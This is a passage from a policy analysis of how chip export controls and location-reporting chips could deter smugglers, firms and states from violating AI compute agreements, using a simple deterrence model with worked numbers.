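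Prison can make L very large for a person, but only if the authorities can find and arrest them. Transformer reports that the shell companies in Malaysia and elsewhere disappear after re-exporting the chips. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers there have little to fear from their own police.

Prosecutors had become more active by late 2026. On 1 October, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one alleged order of 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but according to the indictment, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards that all 27 had gone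 to China.

In March, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that nine people faced charges in Taiwan in September over exports of B300 chips. These cases suggest r has risen, though arrests alone don't show what share of detected smugglers end up in court.

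The delay also weakens the threat. The shipments in Lui's case date mainly from 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came roughly two years after the money came in. If the chips in the 27 servers had reported, a timing check could have shown within days that the servers were not in Kuala Lumpur. The trade could hardly have grown so large if most smugglers had expected to lose by it. Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", and that may prove true for the people now facing trial.

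### Firms with a business to protect

An established cloud company has more to lose than a shell company because it will need new chips, spare parts, software support and bank loans for years. Its supplier can also stop deliveries without proving a crime in court, which makes r higher. Location reports should therefore deter such a company quite well, if the supplier is willing to lose a customer.

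Some of what worries officials may break no rule, though, so there would be no breach for reports to deter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) covers a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers are generally allowed to rent computing power outside China, subject to restrictions on its use and checks against sanctions lists.

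Congress could change what counts as a breach. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, the White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act in November 2026 to restrict Chinese access to US chips in overseas data centres.

### Cutting off a state's chips

A state that depends on imported chips might fear losing its supply more than any other part of L. A small country that wants to build an AI industry cannot design and make advanced chips itself. If it also relies on the United States for protection, it resembles the states that Miller found sanctions threats most likely to deter. Writing the penalty into law would help convince it that the United States would not exempt a friendly country.

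China is much harder to deter, because a seller can only threaten to stop sales that it would otherwise make. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell-class sales, Washington will have no sales in that class left to withhold while the ban lasts. This is another reason for State A to suspend its restrictions when a treaty begins.

China has also given up American chips by choice. Epoch AI records that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. When the United States lifted the restriction that July, China limited imports itself. It may have valued its own chip industry more than the H20, or wanted to avoid depending on a supplier that had just cut it off.

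China is not yet self-sufficient in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Chinese chips are hard to make in large numbers without Western equipment, and that their software is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them. But Transformer reported in 2025 that China planned to triple its AI chip production in 2026.

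The running example shows roughly how fast the threat could fade as State B makes more of its own chips. Suppose State B would lose 30 points from a complete cut-off if it imported all its chips, and that the loss is proportional to the share it imports. At d = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the threat stops working once State B makes about 26% of its chips at home. If r were 0.8, the threat would last until that share reached about 54%. An off switch would in theory make the threat last longer, but State B would be very unlikely to put a foreign off switch in chips it made itself.

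The Match Act, another bill in the Senate's version of the 2026 defence package, would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. That could keep China dependent for longer, but it would also give Beijing another reason to build its own equipment, so the long-term effect on L is unclear.

Evidence on wider sanctions gives little reason to expect that they would deter a major power. *The Global Sanctions Data Base Release 4* finds that sanctions on Russia have reduced its trade with the countries imposing them, but that the average effect is relatively small. Chips might be easier to restrict than trade in general because so few companies make them. But the smuggling estimates suggest that a chip ban also leaks badly, which lowers L for the sanctioned state. Location reports from chips in third countries could tighten the ban and so strengthen the penalty on State B, even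 if State B's own chips sent no reports.

Koch and colleagues found that a threat of military action may be the most effective pressure on states that resist complying. But nobody can make such a threat lightly against a nuclear-armed state.

| Possible violator | What weakens deterrence | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | A low chance of detection, and shell companies that vanish | Location reports on exported chips, and faster prosecutions |
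| Established firm | Deals that are lawful but that officials dislike | Clearer rules, and suppliers willing to stop deliveries |
| Dependent state | Doubt that its ally will punish it | Penalties written into law |
| Major power | Reluctance to confront it, and its ability to replace lost chips | A response agreed in advance with other chip-making countries |

### Proving that you complied

A threat deters State B only if State B can avoid the penalty by complying. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) calls this part of deterrence crucial but often overlooked. It cites the sanctions expert Richard Nephew, who argues that states have little incentive to change their behavior when almost nothing they do will satisfy the governments imposing sanctions.

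Adding one quantity to the condition shows how much this matters. Let f be the chance that State B suffers the penalty even though it has complied. Cheating then adds only the difference between d × r and f to its risk, so deterrence needs

(d × r − f) × L > G

With the original numbers and f = 0.1, L must exceed 28.6 instead of 22.2. If f reached 0.45, State B would run the same risk of being penalized whether or not it complied, so no penalty would deter it.

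Reports can lower f. If State A's analysts wrongly suspect a training run, State B can show them months of signed records and offer to let a neutral expert re-run some of the work. If the records lower f to 0.02, the threshold falls to 23.3. But reports help only when the penalty depends on them. Better evidence of disarmament would not have helped Iraq once Washington seemed ready to keep sanctions in place regardless.

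Reassurance can also reduce the gain from cheating. State B may want a secret run partly because it fears that State A is already training one. Suppose that fear accounts for 4 of the 10 points. If reports from State A's chips convince State B that State A is complying, G falls to 6, and L need only exceed 13.3. This lowers the required L slightly more than raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 would, without anyone having to impose a sanction.

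A reporting-only chip may reassure State B more than one with an off switch, which would add the fear of a foreign shutdown. But if State B suspects that State A is hiding unregistered chips, much of its fear of a secret run will remain.

Companies can benefit from a clean record too. A Malaysian cloud company whose chips have answered every ping for three years could ask BIS for faster approval of its next order. Losing that advantage would add to the penalty for letting chips go to China.
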